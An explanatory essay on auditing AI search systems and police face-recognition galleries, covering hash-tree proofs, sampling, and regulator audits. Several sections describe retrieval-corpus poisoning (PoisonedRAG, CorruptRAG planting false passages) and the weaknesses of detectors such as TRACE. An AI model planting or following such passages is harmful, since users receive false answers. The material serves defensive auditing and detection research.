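On 3 March the operator publishes the root *R*, which is 64 characters long if the hash function is SHA-256. In June a defendant's lawyer asks whether photograph *C* was in the gallery that day. The operator hands over *C*, *H*(*D*) and *h*<sub>AB</sub>, but not *A*, *B* or *D*. The lawyer's expert hashes *C*, joins the result to *H*(*D*) and hashes the pair to get *h*<sub>CD</sub>. The expert then joins *h*<sub>AB</sub> to *h*<sub>CD</sub> and hashes once more. If the result equals *R*, the photograph was in the gallery, because a different photograph would give a different root.

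The proof stays short as the collection grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of items the tree can hold. A corpus of 2.7 million passages needs 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes.

The operator has to publish the root before any dispute, somewhere it can't replace the root unnoticed, such as a regulator's public register. The basic tree can prove only that an item was present. To prove that an item was absent, the operator can sort the entries by their hashes and reveal the two neighbouring entries that the missing item would have fallen between. This works only if an auditor has checked that the operator sorted the whole tree correctly.

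Publishing a collection's root doesn't show that the system searched that collection. A dishonest operator could publish the root of a clean gallery and search a different one, so the auditor still has to repeat some logged searches.

### What random sampling can find

An auditor with access to the contents can inspect a random sample. If a collection has *N* items, *K* of them are faulty and the auditor checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one fault is

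$$P\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

The PoisonedRAG experiments planted five texts per question among about 2.7 million genuine passages. An auditor who checked 10,000 passages at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the five. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to check about 45% of the corpus.

| Fault | Faulty items | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
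|---|---|---|
| Photographs overdue for deletion | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Main malicious campaign on ClawHub | 335 of 2,857 | About 24 |
| Other malicious skills on ClawHub | 6 of 2,857 | About 1,120 |
| Five planted texts | 5 of 2.7 million | About 1.2 million |
| One planted text | 1 of 2.7 million | About 2.6 million |

Reading 1.2 million passages at 30 seconds each would take about 10,000 hours. A language model could read them faster, but it would probably miss most of the false statements, as Zhang and colleagues' screen did.

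Sampling works much better for common faults. British police have kept many custody photographs that they should have deleted, but estimates of the number differ greatly. According to Computer Weekly, Scotland's commissioner put the number in the Police National Database at "hundreds of thousands", while a former commissioner for England and Wales thought there were "probably several million". An auditor could draw 1,000 photographs at random and look up the outcome of each case, which would be most of the work. If 15% were overdue for deletion, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, which should be precise enough to decide between the two estimates.

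To find planted documents, an auditor should start from the questions an attacker would target. Suppose the auditor lists 1,000 important questions, such as those about refunds or drug doses, and reads the ten passages the system retrieves for each. That is at most 10,000 passages, the same number as in the random sample, but they would include nearly every planted text aimed at those questions, because a planted text has to be retrieved to have any effect. This method can miss texts aimed at questions the auditor didn't think of. Checking recent additions and accounts that have added an unusual number of documents partly makes up for this.

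### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a user reports a false answer, the log narrows the search from millions of passages to the few that the model read. The auditor can remove one passage at a time and ask the question again. If removing a passage makes the false answer disappear, that passage probably caused it. This test can fail when two planted passages contain the same claim, because either one may be enough to produce the answer. The auditor then has to remove passages in groups.

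Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, propose a method called TRACE that looks for planted passages before the model answers. It measures the influence of each token, which is a word or part of a word. Write *xᵢ* for the embedding of token *i* in a passage and *y* for the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The influence is

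$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\right\rVert_2$$

This measures how strongly a tiny change in the token's embedding would change the probability that the model writes the phrase.

Suppose five planted passages give 1951 as the year a museum opened. TRACE picks the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If "1951" is among them in at least four passages, it becomes a candidate. TRACE then repeats the measurement with "1951" in place of the phrase. If a token is again among the most influential in at least three passages, TRACE raises an alert.

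The team tested TRACE with the PoisonedRAG attack, six small open models and three sets of questions. The system retrieved five passages per question, the same number the attacker had planted. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of the attacks on nearly all the models. At its most cautious setting, it raised false alarms on 7.68% of the questions without an attack. No single setting achieved both. At the compromise setting described above, it detected 88.13% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.16% of the questions without an attack.

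That false alarm rate is too high for TRACE to block answers by itself. Suppose 10 of 10,000 questions are under attack. TRACE would detect about 9 of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so only about one alert in 150 would be real. The paper acknowledges this and recommends TRACE only as a first screen.

Genuine passages that agree with each other can also trigger TRACE. The team found 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, and tested them on three models. TRACE raised false alarms in 39% of these 51 trials, usually because it had picked out the correct answer. It is also not designed to detect a single planted document, which was enough for the CorruptRAG attack. Because TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, an outsider can't run it on a model that the supplier offers only through an interface.

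However, TRACE is faster than RAGForensics, an earlier method that uses a language model to examine the passages after someone has reported a wrong answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with about 9 for RAGForensics. TRACE also often identifies the answer that the attacker wanted, which gives an investigator something to search for in the rest of the corpus.

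### Audits of police galleries

The most extensive recent audits of police galleries come from Britain. In August 2026 the ICO, the data protection regulator, reported on five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists the main weaknesses. Forces needed clearer records of what personal information they used, where it came from and who received it. They also had to make sure that photographs for searches after the event came from appropriate sources and weren't kept too long.

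*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was better for live face recognition than for searches of stored images. This may be because police compile a watchlist for each operation, whereas a custody gallery accumulates over decades. But the comparison is partly between different forces. In Leicestershire, for example, the ICO audited only searches of stored images because the force wasn't using live recognition (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

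The ICO's audits of police facial recognition examined how forces manage the technology. They were not detailed assessments of the technology itself, according to Keaney (2025) in *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT*. The ICO agreed the scope of its first audit with the two forces beforehand, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. Computer Weekly also reports that the audit did not establish whether unlawfully kept custody photographs end up on watchlists. To find out, an auditor would need to compare each watchlist entry with the outcome of the person's case.

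The police inspectorate for England and Wales looked more closely at how officers use the results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*, reports that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted probe images that were blurred or contained several faces. An outsider who could only send test queries would not have found these problems.

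The inspectors also found custody photographs that forces should have deleted, 14 years after the High Court ruled against keeping photographs of unconvicted people in this way. One obstacle is that the national database cannot delete photographs in bulk, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*. An audit can identify photographs overdue for deletion, but someone still has to change the software or delete them one at a time.

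### Audits of AI search

Outsiders have mostly had to audit AI search through its answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. ChatGPT, for example, named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death.

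An auditor can't tell from the answers alone what caused such an error. The search index may have contained only old pages, the system may have failed to retrieve a new one, or the model may have ignored what it retrieved. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an auditor could identify the cause from a log of the retrieved passages. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for readers, although other researchers could check the broadcasters' judgements against the recorded answers. The companies have since replaced the models.

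An audit can also change the collection it measures. The BBC normally blocked AI companies from its site, but it lifted the block for an earlier test of the same four assistants in December 2024. The results therefore apply to assistants that could read the BBC's pages, which ordinary users' assistants often couldn't. An auditor could measure the effect of such a block by asking the same questions before and after it is lifted.

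### Checking a secret list

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, keeps a list of image fingerprints that platforms use to detect known illegal pictures. An ordinary auditor can't check the list, because possessing the pictures the fingerprints were made from is a crime. A wrong entry could lead a platform to report an innocent user to the police.

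In 2023 the centre hired an outside company, Concentrix, to compare the pictures and videos behind the fingerprints with the legal definition. The centre reported that 99.99% of those reviewed met it. A few authorised people can therefore inspect a secret collection and publish only the result. Even an error rate of 0.01%, however, would mean 100 wrong entries in a list of a million. The audit also did not cover entries added later, or whether a given platform uses the list that Concentrix checked.

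In 2021, Apple proposed a way to address the last problem when it planned to compare photographs on users' phones with such a list. It promised to publish a root hash of the encrypted list so that users could confirm that their phones held the same version as everyone else's. A published hash can show that a list has changed, but not that the change was justified. Apple also planned to include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, so that no single government could add a political image. Critics still feared that governments would force Apple to extend the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

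### Access, independence and cost

Even a regulator with legal powers may not learn about a fault if the operator doesn't mention it. In December 2025 the ICO said it had only just been told about bias in the algorithm that searches the Police National Database, "despite regular engagement" with the Home Office and police bodies (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). An auditor therefore needs the right to run its own searches and choose its own samples, as well as read the operator's documents.

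The Metropolitan Police notes that its data protection officer sits on its face recognition board and can oversee the technology's use from that position. Such an officer knows the system well and can object early, but works for the force and takes part in the meetings that an outsider would examine. It is a smaller problem if the operator commissions the auditor, provided the auditor controls the method and publishes the findings. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* records that the department itself requested the police inspection after the bias came to light. The inspectors still criticised both the police and the state of the law.

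Cost determines how often anyone can repeat an audit. The ICO's programme took about a year and covered five of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, while their galleries changed every day. Between audits, a program can publish a new root each night, repeat a fixed set of queries and count photographs past their deletion date. Inspectors can then spend their time on what a program can't judge, such as whether an officer had other evidence before making an arrest.

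### Snapshots of data that should be gone

Keeping old versions of a gallery can defeat the purpose of deletion. Suppose police delete a man's photograph on 4 March, after his acquittal. If they keep a full copy of the 3 March gallery for six months, the photograph stays on their computers until September, and a thief or a curious employee could search for it.

For most disputes, police don't need the full copy. The log of each search contains the candidates and their scores, and a record of the gallery's size and make-up lets an expert estimate the risk of a false match. An expert needs the whole gallery only to repeat the search, for instance with a better probe or different software. Police could encrypt the copy, leave the key with a court and have the key destroyed after a fixed period. The logged candidate lists also contain photographs of innocent people, so they need a time limit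 too.

A hash tree lets an operator keep evidence of the old version without keeping the photographs. But anyone with a copy of a photograph can hash it, look for a match among the stored hashes, and learn that the person had been in the gallery. The operator can prevent this by attaching a secret random number to each photograph before hashing it, then destroying the number when it deletes the photograph. After that, nobody can link the remaining hash to the person. But nobody can prove that the photograph was ever in the gallery either, including the person it shows, who may want to sue over a search made while it was there.
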